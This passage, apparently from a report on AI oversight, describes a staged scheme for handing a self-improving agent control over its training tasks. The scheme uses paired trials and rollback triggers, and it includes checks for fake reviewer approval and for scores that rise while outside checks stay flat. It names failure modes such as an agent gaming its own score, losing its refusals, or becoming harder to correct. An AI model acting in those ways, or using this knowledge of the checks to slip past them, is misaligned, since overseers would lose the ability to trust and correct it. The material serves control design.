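An **outcome-based** evaluation measures how fast the agent improves on held-out tasks when it directs its own learning. The improvement@k measure in *Hyperagents* is one example. Such an evaluation captures what designers ultimately care about, but it measures metacognition only indirectly. An agent that chooses badly what to learn may still improve quickly because its underlying model is strong, its budget is large or its tasks are easy.

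A **task-based** evaluation measures how quickly the agent learns an unfamiliar task, called a probe. This is more direct, but a model that read about the subject in training may appear to learn fast when it is only remembering. A probe is also no longer unfamiliar after one use, so designers need a supply of them. They have to give the same probes to an agent that follows a fixed learning plan, as a comparison, because an easy probe makes any plan look good.

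A **component-level** evaluation tests one function at a time, such as estimating difficulty or choosing a learning method. It is the best kind for deciding whether to hand over a single function. But judging a choice requires knowing what the alternatives would have achieved. Suppose an agent can practise any of five subjects. To grade its choice, the designer has to copy the agent and train one copy on each subject. With five runs per subject to average out luck, grading one decision takes 25 training runs. Testing functions separately also doesn't show whether the agent combines its decisions well.

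All three can go out of date as the agent improves, as fixed evaluators do. They also depend on being able to see what the agent decided and why. A handover should therefore include regular retests and a way to take the function back.

### A sample rule for handing over task choice

The rule below is a hypothetical example for an agent that trains in rounds, and its thresholds are invented. At the start, a handcrafted rule chooses the practice tasks.

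The evidence comes from paired trials. The training process makes two copies of the agent and gives them equal computing budgets. It trains one on tasks chosen by the handcrafted rule and the other on tasks chosen by the agent. Both copies then take an outside test of fresh tasks.

| Stage | Who chooses the practice tasks | When the agent moves up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | The rule; the agent's choices count only in trials | Over ten paired trials, the agent's choices lead by more than two standard errors |
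| 2. Half control | Each chooses half | After 25 rounds, the agent's choices still lead in five new trials, with no alarms |
| 3. Control within limits | The agent, from subjects that people permit | – |

Suppose that in the first ten trials, the copies raise their scores by an average of 2.0 points with the rule's tasks and 3.1 with the agent's, a lead of 1.1 points for the agent. If the difference varies between trials with a standard deviation of 1.2, its standard error is 1.2/√10, or 0.38. The lead is more than the required two standard errors, or 0.76, so the agent moves to stage 2.

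In stages 2 and 3, the process runs five paired trials in every 25 rounds. It takes control back in any of these cases:

- **The agent's choices fall behind.** If they do worse than the rule's on average over the five trials, the agent drops one stage.
- **Its limits weaken.** If it refuses a fixed set of 500 harmful requests at a rate more than 3 points below its rate in stage 1, it returns to stage 1 and the process restores the last version that passed.
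- **It becomes harder to correct.** If a standard set of corrections has less than 80% of its original effect, the same thing happens.

Moving up a stage takes stronger evidence than moving down, because keeping a mediocre rule for too long only slows learning. The chance of taking control back by mistake is still small. If the agent's true lead is 1.1 points, the average of five trials will fall below zero about 2% of the time. A refusal rate of 98%, measured on 500 requests, varies by about 0.6 points by chance, so a 3-point fall is unlikely to be random. The trials add about a fifth to the cost of training, but they keep the handcrafted rule in working order in case people need it again.

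Three conditions are not in the table. The agent can't edit the thresholds, the tests or the list of permitted subjects. When developers replace the underlying model, the agent starts again at stage 1, because the earlier trials tested a different model. At every stage, the agent practices only in a sandbox. Liu and van der Schaar say that agents shouldn't learn by trial and error in the real world until people can monitor them continuously and step in quickly.

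A designer could write a similar rule for choosing learning methods, with longer trials. The approach fails for goals because a paired trial must judge both copies by the same standard. If the agent chose the standard, each copy could win by its own standard.

### Signs of a bad split

People may be approving changes that they can't assess. A typical sign is that they approve nearly everything and spend no longer on a large change than a small one. A designer can check for this by adding changes with known faults to the queue. If reviewers catch 3 out of 20, their approval adds delay and little protection. Ji and colleagues point out that the way a system presents its signals affects whether people check them, ignore them or trust them too much. Interfaces that require people to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation can reduce overreliance, though they take more effort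 to use. If better presentation doesn't help, reviewers should see fewer changes, or an automatic test should replace the reviewers where a reliable one exists.

Progress may also stop whenever people step away. If the agent is only waiting for approvals, the pause is part of the design. But people often do work that the official process doesn't record, such as rewording a confusing task or restarting a run that keeps repeating the same steps. A designer can ask them to leave the system alone for ten rounds and compare the number of accepted improvements with the ten rounds before. If the number falls sharply, their messages and edits from the earlier rounds will show which decisions they were making. Those decisions belong in the inventory, and the designer can choose whether to hand them over or keep them and account for the work they take.

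The most serious sign is a score that rises while outside checks stay flat. It suggests the agent has too much influence over what its score measures, through its choice of tasks, its evaluator or its memory. People can produce the same pattern by training on situations too close to the test, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The designer should stop expanding the agent's control and return the function it acquired most recently to the rule or person that had it before. If the score and the outside checks then start to move together again, that function probably caused the problem. If they don't, the score itself may be faulty, in which case people will have to replace it before they hand over anything else.
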